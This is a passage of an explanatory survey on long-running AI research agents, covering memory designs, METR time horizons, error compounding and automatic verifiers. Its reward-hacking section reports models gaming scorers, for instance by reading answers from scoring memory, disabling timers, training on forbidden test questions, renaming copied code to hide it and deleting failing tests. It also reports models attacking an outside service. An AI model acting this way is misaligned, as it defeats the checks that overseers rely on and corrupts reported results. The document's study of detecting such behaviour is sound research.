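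They measure the length of a run in cumulative tokens, the total text the models read and write across all calls. Hours are a poor measure because ten agents can do far more in an hour than one, and because a slow test takes up time without using the model. Agents reread their history at every step, so a billion-token run contains much less than a billion tokens of new text. In the runs where Zhang and colleagues broke down token use, only about 1% of the tokens were the model's output, and over 90% were input it had already processed and could read from a cache at a lower price.

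Whether one long session is worth its tokens depends on how much the agent learns within it. Suppose an agent learned nothing and simply made independent attempts, keeping the best. A run with $k$ times as many attempts as another would then produce the better solution with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

so doubling the budget should win two times out of three. If a session of double length wins more often than that, the agent is building on its earlier work. If it wins less often, two separate sessions would probably have been a better use of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues cite a September 2026 study by Kaiyuan Liu and others that made a comparison of this kind with coding agents, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents improved faster than independent attempts at first, then fell below them as the sessions grew. Beyond that point, several shorter sessions can beat one long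 session on the same budget.

A new session's results depend heavily on what it inherits and when it starts. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs from two engineering benchmarks. Starting again from nothing after an agent had quit gained 4.4 and 3.5 points out of 100, because it used leftover time, but replacing an agent that was still working lost 5.8 and 5.1 points. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) likewise reports that continuous experience beats independent restarts. These findings fit reasonably well with the results from *Fork-and-Flush* and Engram, where the new agents lost the conversation but kept the work.

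SLA did well in its own tests. One task was to rewrite a small program so that it needed fewer clock cycles on a simulated processor. Over three runs, SLA averaged 1,112 cycles, against 1,276 for the strongest of three other systems. SLA matched that system's final result after 68 million tokens, while the other system needed 986 million. On four large software projects, SLA trailed the best competitor after a quarter of the budget and led at the end, but each system was run only once.

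In another test, Zhang and colleagues let the Workers read the full record and one another's candidates. The one full run with this extra information ended at 1,336 cycles, 224 worse than SLA's average, and shorter tests on two tasks also gave worse results. The comparison supports choosing carefully what each agent sees, but it does not test whether clearing the conversation between calls helped, because every version did that.

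### Carrying lessons from one task to the next

Engram and SLA use memory within a single problem. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can also carry lessons from one problem to the next, as human researchers do. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each task. The nine families of tasks included forecasting electricity use, predicting categories from tables, and finding the equation behind noisy data. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout the sequence, and another started afresh on every task.

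Their main measure rewards good solutions that come early. If $r(t)$ is the best score on a hidden test by time $t$, and $B$ is the time allowed, then

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B r(t)\,dt.$$

The score counts as zero until the agent submits a valid solution, so the average score over the run depends heavily on speed. If two runs each submit one solution worth 80 points, the first after 10 of the 30 minutes and the second after 19, their averages are 53 and 29.

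The table gives the advantage of keeping memory, in points out of 100:

| Agent | Average over the whole budget | With equal numbers of candidates | Clock starts at first valid solution | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +6.5 | +6.6 | +7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

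Memory helped all five agents on the main measure, mostly because they reached a first valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 took 9.5 minutes with memory and 18.7 without. When time was counted from that first solution, most of Kimi's advantage disappeared. Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage because memory also improved its first solutions, by 7 points on average. When Qin and colleagues also subtracted the first solution's score, no agent had any advantage left. So there is no sign that memory made any agent better at improving a solution once it had one.

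Sonnet also had the most room to improve, since its final scores without memory were the lowest. Two of the nine families, equation finding and energy forecasting, account for nearly nine-tenths of its average final gain of 7.6 points, and its median gain was only 1.3 points. Most of the comparisons used a single pair of runs.

In a separate test on the energy tasks, notes from unrelated tasks helped agents about as much as notes from related ones, which raises doubts about what was helping. Agents started each task afresh but received "insight cards" that agents had written after earlier experiments. Each card gave a claim, the evidence for it, a level of confidence and the conditions under which it might fail. Compared with having no cards, Sonnet's final score was 14.7 points higher with cards from related tasks and 14.9 points higher with cards from unrelated tasks. For GPT-5.4, the gains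 were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Perhaps any set of research notes prompts these models to work more carefully. With only four tasks, the result could also be due to chance.

Relevant cards changed what the agents tried. On a solar-power task, the cards suggested modelling a pattern that repeats every 96 time steps, plus a correction. A GPT agent treated this as a hypothesis to test. It checked the data, found that the pattern repeated about every 288 steps, and kept the idea with the new period. Its final error was 0.41, against 0.48 with unrelated cards. On an energy task, Sonnet read that a particular type of model had given the best known result, took that more or less as the answer, and built another model of the same type. Its error was 0.59, worse than the 0.54 it got both with unrelated cards and with no memory.

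### One failure, recorded in two ways

A mistake by Opus 5 in the same study shows how much the wording of a lesson can matter. On its first task in one sequence, the agent compared five models, training each five times on different parts of the data. It waited for the comparison to finish, and the deadline passed before it had saved any solution. It correctly diagnosed the mistake and wrote itself a rule. The right-hand column below gives a hypothetical alternative to that rule.

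| | General rule (real) | Record with conditions (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| The note | "Write a valid final within the first ~3 minutes, before any tuning." | Started a long comparison with nothing saved, waited for it, and missed the deadline. Save a simple solution first and put a time limit on long runs. With a solution saved, use the remaining time to try stronger models. Evidence: log of task 1. |
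| What the next agent does | Trains a quick model on a 150,000-row sample, makes two valid submissions and stays close to the safe option. | Saves the same quick model, then trains on more of the data and compares other types of model until time runs out. |

The agent that followed the real rule scored 0.978 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The copy with no memory combined 11 neural networks, made eight valid submissions and scored 0.998. Other programs were sharing the machine during these runs, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Qin and colleagues recommend storing such lessons with the conditions that produced them and criteria for revising them. An agent could still ignore the conditions, much as Druga's model sometimes ignored a correct memory.

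Notes about ideas need the same care. "Integer programming raises the cost" would have been an accurate note on Engram's $1,104 result, but it would have steered later agents away from the method that reached $644. SLA's summaries automatically separate ideas that ran properly but did not help from ideas whose code crashed or gave incorrect output. This is useful because a crash is weak evidence against an idea.

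### Épi: lessons with evidence, and a measure fixed in advance

Épi (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep this kind of context. Its memory holds lessons, each linked to the conditions and evidence that support it, and "dead ends", each with the reason the agent gave up. The entries point to saved code and results, so the agent can check a lesson in a later session before relying on it. At the end of each session, the agent leaves a handover note on the current state and the next steps. A different model reviews the scores, the attempts so far and the agent's interpretation of them, and Épi saves this review for later sessions.

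Before an investigation starts, Huang and colleagues fix what they call a ruler. It specifies the form of a valid answer, the quantity to improve, the best earlier result and the smallest gain that counts. For a quantity $f$ that the agent should make as small as possible, with earlier best $b$ and minimum gain $\delta$, Épi accepts a solution $x$ only if the verifier finds it valid and

$$b - f(x) \geq \delta.$$

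If $f$ takes only whole-number values, for instance, $\delta$ might be 1. Fixing $\delta$ in advance prevents anyone from deciding, after seeing the results, that a rounding difference was progress. The agent can change its methods during the investigation, but not how progress is measured.

Épi, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, produced 120 results in a few days that beat the best earlier values in the literature or in public registries. People chose the questions and supplied source material, sometimes including a published solution to start from. Of these results, 97 are geometric packings, where the aim is to fit shapes into as small a container as possible or to fit larger shapes into a fixed one. Versions of a problem with different settings count separately. Many of the gains are probably of limited interest outside the field. For example, Épi fitted 34 regular pentagons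 into a triangle whose sides were 0.0445% shorter than in the published arrangement.

Three more records are other kinds of construction, and the remaining 20 are numerical bounds, some of which are more informative to mathematicians. A constant that describes the number of ways to place $n$ queens on an $n \times n$ chessboard so that none attacks another is now known to lie in an interval about 84 times narrower than before. Other bounds prove that the Cohn–Elkies linear program, a standard method for finding upper limits on how densely spheres can pack, cannot give the exact maximum density in 10 or 11 dimensions.

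The records are good evidence that the whole system works on problems with checkable answers, but weak evidence about its memory, because Épi also had branching, outside review and very strong models. A lighter version, Épi-turbo, keeps the memory but runs in one continuous session where possible, with the review switched off. On 30 optimisation tasks with a budget of $20 each, it scored 5.4% higher in total than Codex with the same model, at 64% of the cost. The higher score came mainly from faster programs, but Codex found the better solution on 61 of the 119 test cases that could be compared, Épi-turbo on 18, and they tied on 40.

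## How long a task can agents finish, and why do long runs go wrong?

An agent's running time is a poor measure of how hard its task was. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. By late 2026, the best public models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a working week. They manage much less on everyday research work. Long runs also sometimes fail for reasons that have little to do with how difficult each step is.

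### How METR measures the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so people who needed 2, 4 and 8 hours would give a task length of 4 hours. It then runs an agent on every task, normally six times, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

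$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The point where the same curve reaches 80% is the 80% horizon.

The professionals see each task for the first time, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

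### The values in 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached about five hours by the end of that year, according to the survey *Long-Horizon Autonomy*. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a longest horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

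METR was running out of hard tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a measured time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Many of the human times were also estimated rather than measured. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

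In November METR added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them to assess newer models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

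The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

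The same proportional increase in task length can represent different amounts of progress, depending on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

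### Hours of running and hours of human work

A 40-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a week might take an agent a day or less.

A long run can consist of many short tasks. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could do them in parallel. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments over two days. Each started from the best program so far, but the run was arguably still closer to 700 short tasks than to one long one. The longest unattended stretches in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Their length depends on what users ask for and how much they trust the agent, as well as on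 what the agent can do.

### Horizons on real research work

Data from inside AI companies show much shorter horizons. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

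The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from a general capability index that METR's method would have given the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The difference is too large to ignore, although the comparison is a bit rough. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and people may give agents tasks that nobody could complete. If more than a fifth of short tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

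Work that depends on judgement is also hard for agents. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

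### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. The probability of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, this is about 37%.

Now add a check after every step that catches a fraction $c$ of errors, and let the agent repeat a rejected step until the check accepts it. Each attempt is correct with probability $p$, or wrong but accepted with probability $(1-p)(1-c)$. The step therefore ends up correct with probability

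$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

If the check catches 90% of errors, $q = 0.99/0.991 \approx 0.999$, and all 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time, because the check reduces the error rate per step roughly tenfold.

This calculation assumes that retries are independent, but an agent that misunderstands a step may make the same mistake again. If retries can't fix half of its errors, the probability of success drops from 90% to about 58%. A checker that shares the agent's misunderstanding will also catch fewer errors.

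False alarms do less harm when they are random. If the check wrongly rejects 20% of correct steps, success falls only to about 88%, but the agent needs about 126 attempts instead of 101. A faulty test that always rejects the correct answer is much worse, since the agent can pass it only by spoiling good work or tampering with the test. (How checks fail is a subject of its own.)

Correlation between steps can make a flawless run more likely. Suppose one run in ten has a 10% error rate per step, perhaps because the agent misread the task, and the other nine have no errors. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of runs succeed, compared with 37% if errors were independent. *Long-Horizon Autonomy* cites a 2025 analysis by Shvets which found that errors cluster at key decisions, in about 5% to 10% of a model's output. If so, checking those few decisions carefully may help more than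 checking everything lightly.

The assumption that any error is fatal is also too pessimistic for most agents. When a program crashes, it produces an error message, and the agent can usually fix the fault and carry on. So the $p$ in the formula should be the chance of avoiding an error that the agent never repairs, which is higher than the chance of avoiding all errors.

### A constant rate of failure

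In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's data. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate halves with every additional 50% horizon:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The longest task an agent can complete with success rate $s$ is then

$$t_s = h \log_2 (1/s).$$

The 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is only about 0.014 of it. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes.

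METR's results for GPT-5 do not fit Ord's model very well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The table compares Ord's model with the logistic curve that passes through those two points.

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
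| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 6% | 24% |

GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and the logistic curve implies that it succeeds more often on long ones. OpenAI's internal figures suggest that success falls even more gradually as tasks get longer. They put success at 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and the 80% horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 80%, at about 12 minutes. If both figures cover similar work, the 80% horizon would be around a tenth of the 50% horizon or less.

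The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for the agent. In repeated attempts at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task carried the same risk per minute, GPT-5 should succeed six times out of six on fewer than one task in ten. Ord's model could still describe individual tasks if each had its own failure rate, and averaging over such tasks would produce a flatter curve like the one in the table. Repeating a run helps mostly on the third of tasks with mixed results.

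Estimates of the 99% horizon are close to guesswork. For GPT-5, Ord's model gives about 2 minutes and the logistic curve about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish this figure because estimating it would require many more short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

The failure rate may also rise during a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied words turn by turn and asked for a running total. Accuracy fell over the turns, even for models that made almost no mistakes at first.

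To find out why models made more mistakes as a task went on, researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models got the next turn wrong, so the length of the text was not the only cause of the decline. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reason before they answer mostly did not, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

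This experiment is now mainly of historical interest because nearly all current agents use reasoning models. An agent's history can still hurt its performance in other ways. In *Fork-and-Flush*, for example, the agents got stuck on an early idea.

Sinha and colleagues also explained why small gains in accuracy can matter so much. With independent errors, the number of steps an agent can complete with 50% success is

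$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly register on a test of single steps, makes the possible task ten times as long.

### How long runs fail in practice

Agents often stop before finishing a task. Early harnesses for Claude had this problem, and it varies between models. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor found an Opus model tended to stop early and take shortcuts on long projects, while a GPT model kept going. A simple remedy is a loop that restarts the agent whenever it stops and asks whether it has finished.

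Restarts help less once an agent has decided that its solution cannot be improved, as happened in the billion-token CORAL run that Zhang and colleagues studied. The formula $p^n$ does not describe this kind of failure, because the later steps need not contain errors when the agent has stopped doing anything that could succeed or fail.

Repeated work also wastes a run, but it is harder to notice because the agents look busy. In another CORAL run, two agents started from the same program, built the same feature and got the same score. Both then worked on the next feature too, although one had posted a note claiming it. A single agent can also repeat itself, for example by reintroducing a bug it fixed earlier in the session.

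An agent can also drift from its original goal. Osmani attributes this to repeated summaries, each of which may lose some detail of the user's request. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a particular instruction, that instruction would survive 20 summaries only 36% of the time. Keeping the original request in a file and having the agent reread it avoids this loss. An agent may also replace the goal with an easier one, for example by deleting a failing test so that the remaining tests pass. Rereading the request may not be enough to prevent that.

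### Reports of day-long runs

Companies often announce how long their agents have worked alone. Anthropic reported more than 30 hours of autonomous coding with a Claude Sonnet model, including a run that produced an 11,000-line chat application similar to Slack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition includes no success rate, so a system could meet it while failing most such tasks.

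These reports are anecdotes, so they show that such a run is possible but not how often one works. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise that lower limit to 74%, if the company had decided to count all ten before seeing the results.

For its report to count as a measurement, a company would have to set the task and the standard for success in advance and publish every attempt, including the failures. It would also have to record each time a person stepped in, estimate how long the work would take a skilled person, and let someone outside the project check the result. Cost is an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a single long run at hundreds to thousands of dollars, and they could afford only one run per system for most of their comparisons.

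## How can results be checked automatically, and how do those checks fail?

An agent that runs hundreds of experiments over a weekend produces more results than anyone could check by hand, so software has to do most of the checking. Automatic checks mostly fail because the agent finds a way to pass whether or not the result is true, or because the software checks so many candidates that some pass by luck.

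### Six kinds of verifier

| Verifier | Cost | Delay | What a pass establishes | How a false result gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Little computing, but writing the formal proof can be a big job | Seconds to hours | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement differs from what people meant |
| Software tests | Almost nothing per run, though good tests take skilled work | Seconds to hours | The program works in the tested cases | The fault lies in an untested case, or the agent wrote the program to suit the tests |
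| Simulator | Computing time | Seconds to weeks | The design works in the simulated world | The simulator omits something important or has a bug that the agent exploits |
| Held-out test | Small, until someone has to collect new data | Minutes to hours | The result holds for new cases of the same kind | The answers have leaked, or the agent has used the test too often |
| Repeated experiment | The full cost of the experiment, every time | Minutes for a small program, years for a clinical trial | The effect was not a one-off | Every repetition has the same fault |
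| Review by a second model | Cents to tens of dollars | Minutes | Another reader found no serious fault | The reviewer shares the author's mistaken assumptions or misses one line in a long record |

Proof checkers are the strictest automatic checks, and mathematicians now use them on famous theorems. A checker for a language such as Lean verifies every step, so it catches any gap in the argument unless the checker itself has a bug. The weak point is the formal statement of the theorem, which can be mistranslated. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation of an ordinary formula can produce a different and much easier theorem. Cornelio and colleagues note that a person has to catch such errors, and that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms from which a proof could start.

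Simulators have a similar weakness. Engram's plan for copying data cost only $622 in a simulator, but a real network might behave differently. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an older case in which a virtual body that was supposed to learn to walk instead used a simulator bug to slide along the ground.

### Why checking is often easier than finding

Many answers are much easier to check than to find. To fit 34 pentagons into a small triangle, Épi had to choose two coordinates and an angle for each pentagon, 102 numbers in all. To check the arrangement, a program only has to confirm that every pentagon lies inside the triangle and that none of the 561 pairs overlap.

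This advantage disappears if the claim is that no smaller triangle would do, because one arrangement can't prove a claim about every possible arrangement. Sometimes an extra piece of data, called a certificate, makes such a claim easy to check. Huang and colleagues required the agent to find a certificate for every rigorous numerical bound, with exact arithmetic or strict control of rounding errors. Most claims about nature have no such certificate. In medicine, the check may be a clinical trial, as Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*.

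Noise can make checking an improvement take longer than finding it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, the record is now under two minutes. METR (2026) had agents work on the speedrun and reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times to separate real gains from noise. At about 85 seconds each, 40 runs take nearly an hour. One human contributor produced one of the later records in only ten minutes of work, though he called this unrepresentative.

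Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. METR observes that companies may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before anyone knows whether a change to how they train their largest models works.

### Two cases of reward hacking

In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring software worked out the right answer first, then timed o3's program and compared its output with that answer. o3 wrote a program that searched the scoring software's memory for the answer and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time. METR later asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time.

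METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how the staff found such cases. On one set of tasks, they read the runs with suspiciously high scores by hand. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, and found many more attempts, including failed ones. On tasks with a maximum score of 1, a high score wasn't suspicious, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and checked the runs it flagged. Neither method was reliable. In a comparison on runs by an older Claude model, the two methods found five hacks in total, but only two were found by both.

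Asking o3 not to cheat made no difference on one task, where it planned a hack in 80% of 20 runs either way. Newer agents may respond better. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it.

In a second case, from automated AI research, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's own questions. Breaking this rule would raise an agent's score, so the score could not expose the violation. The researchers therefore had a language model audit each run's code and data. In an extended set of runs, it raised 23 flags against five agents.

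Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test and, in one run, renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Opus 4.6 had the highest average score of any agent and also the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that the rules forbade a source of training data, then used it at about hour seven. By then the rule had probably dropped out of its context window. The auditor is itself a language model, so some flags may be wrong and some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

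Cheating can also look like good research practice. The coding company Cursor audited Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real software bugs that people had already fixed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of its successes, the agent had looked up the known fix instead of working it out. A programmer at work would be right to look it up, but doing so badly inflated the score as a measure of what the agent could do on an unsolved problem. The score dropped sharply when Cursor blocked the agent's access to the project's history and most of the internet.

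Deciding whether a change counts as a hack can require an expert. In the NanoGPT runs, agents stopped training as soon as the score reached the target, or froze part of the network just before. The contest's maintainer rejected these changes as brittle, although some of the underlying techniques were reasonable. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, and those ideas accounted for 50% to 60% of the models' speedup.

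Some hacks are discovered only by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. According to Rogero, the models had already been misusing one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months, and the company noticed only when the system crashed.

METR warns that penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it hacking the scoring software also rewards hacks too subtle for the monitor to catch. It suggests repairing the flaw in the software instead, which works only for flaws that someone finds.

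### A thousand hypotheses, ten of them true

Most positive results can be false even when the agent doesn't cheat. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. Its experiments detect 80% of true effects (their power) and wrongly confirm 5% of false hypotheses (their false-positive rate). Then 8 of the 10 true hypotheses pass, along with about 50 of the 990 false ones, so only about 14% of the positive results are true.

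If $\pi$ is the share of hypotheses that are true, $w$ the power, $\alpha$ the false-positive rate and $m$ the number of independent tests a hypothesis must pass, then the share of survivors that are true is

$$\frac{\pi w^m}{\pi w^m + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m}.$$

Repeating each positive experiment once leaves 6.4 true and 2.5 false results on average, so about 72% are true. A second repetition raises this to 98%. The first round adds only 58 experiments to the original 1,000. Repeating also eliminates some true hypotheses, and only about half of the original 10 are left after two rounds.

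The calculation depends heavily on the repetitions being independent. Suppose half of the false positives come from a fault that every repetition shares, such as a contaminated sample or a bug in the analysis. After one repetition, only about 20% of the results that pass are true, and further repetitions with the same fault hardly help. Adam's mistake about the yeast gene YIL033C was of this kind, because the growth difference was real and would have appeared again.

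Proposing better hypotheses helps about as much as repeating experiments. If 10% of hypotheses were true instead of 1%, 64% of positive results from a single test would be correct. The real share of true hypotheses varies a lot. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. The first rewrite was often an improvement, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace.

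### The best of a thousand equal variants

Luck also inflates the score of whichever candidate an agent keeps. Suppose it tries 1,000 variants of a program that are all equally good, with a true score of 70. It scores each one independently, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 0.3 points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be around

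$$70 + 3.24 \times 0.3 \approx 71.$$

The winning variant looks one point better than the rest, even though all the variants are equally good. Anyone who saw only the winner's score would find it convincing, because a single variant would score that high by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

Trying more variants inflates the top score only slightly more, by about 0.75 points for the best of 100 and 1.2 for the best of 10,000. Using four times as much test data halves the measurement error, which helps more than trying fewer variants. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible if the variants' true scores differ. If those also vary by about 0.3 points, the winner would score 1.4 points above average, and half of that lead would be real.

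In Hu and Tang's experiments, a model's score on a small, reused set of questions overstated its accuracy on new ones. At each step, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on the reused set. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the reused set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably improve the final result.

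METR's NanoGPT runs had the same problem. The logs for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed progress, but METR found no improvement when it reran the final programs. The reruns did confirm gains of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and about 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

### Fresh data and limited answers

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. In the example above, the new score would average 70. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain, although any single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A test set can be used this way only once, because if a researcher sees a disappointing result and sends the agent back to try again, the test set becomes part of the search.

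Reusing a test does more damage when an agent builds on its earlier scores. If 1,000 programs answer a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best will score about 55%. Suppose an agent that sees only the scores, not the correct answers, reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and then lets all 1,000 programs vote on each question. The combined program will score about 79% on this test but still only 50% on new questions. An agent that keeps every small gain and builds on it does a milder version of this.

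Statisticians call such a search adaptive because each question to the data depends on earlier answers. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions that a test set of $n$ examples can support may grow exponentially with $n$ if the researcher fixes them all in advance, but only in proportion to $n$ if the search is adaptive and the researcher takes no precautions.

One precaution is to limit what the agent learns from the test. Suppose it can ask only 20 times whether a program passes, and gets only a yes or a no each time. There are then about a million possible sequences of answers, so the risk of a misleading final score is at most about a million times the risk for one program chosen in advance. With 5,000 test questions, the chance that a program chosen in advance scores at least 5 percentage points too high is below 1 in 70 billion, so the overall risk is below 1 in 65,000.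 Exact scores would reveal much more to the agent. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents this argument, along with a method that allows far more questions.

Their method, Thresholdout, stands between the agent and the held-out data. Suppose a program scores 84 on the training data and 83 on the held-out data, and the permitted difference is 2 points. Thresholdout only confirms that the training score is about right, so the agent learns almost nothing about the held-out data. The next program scores 90 in training and 83 on the held-out data. This time the agent learns that the program has overfitted and gets the held-out score with some random noise added, perhaps 83.4. The answer also uses up one unit of a fixed budget. (The method adds noise to the comparison with the threshold too, so that the agent can't work out exactly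 where it lies.)

Only overfitting uses up the budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the agent overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. When the budget runs out, someone has to collect new data. The noise makes the method a poor fit for small test sets. The guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same population, and it assumes that the agent has no other route to the data. The agents in PostTrainBench that downloaded the test questions would have bypassed the method.

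### Models that judge their own work

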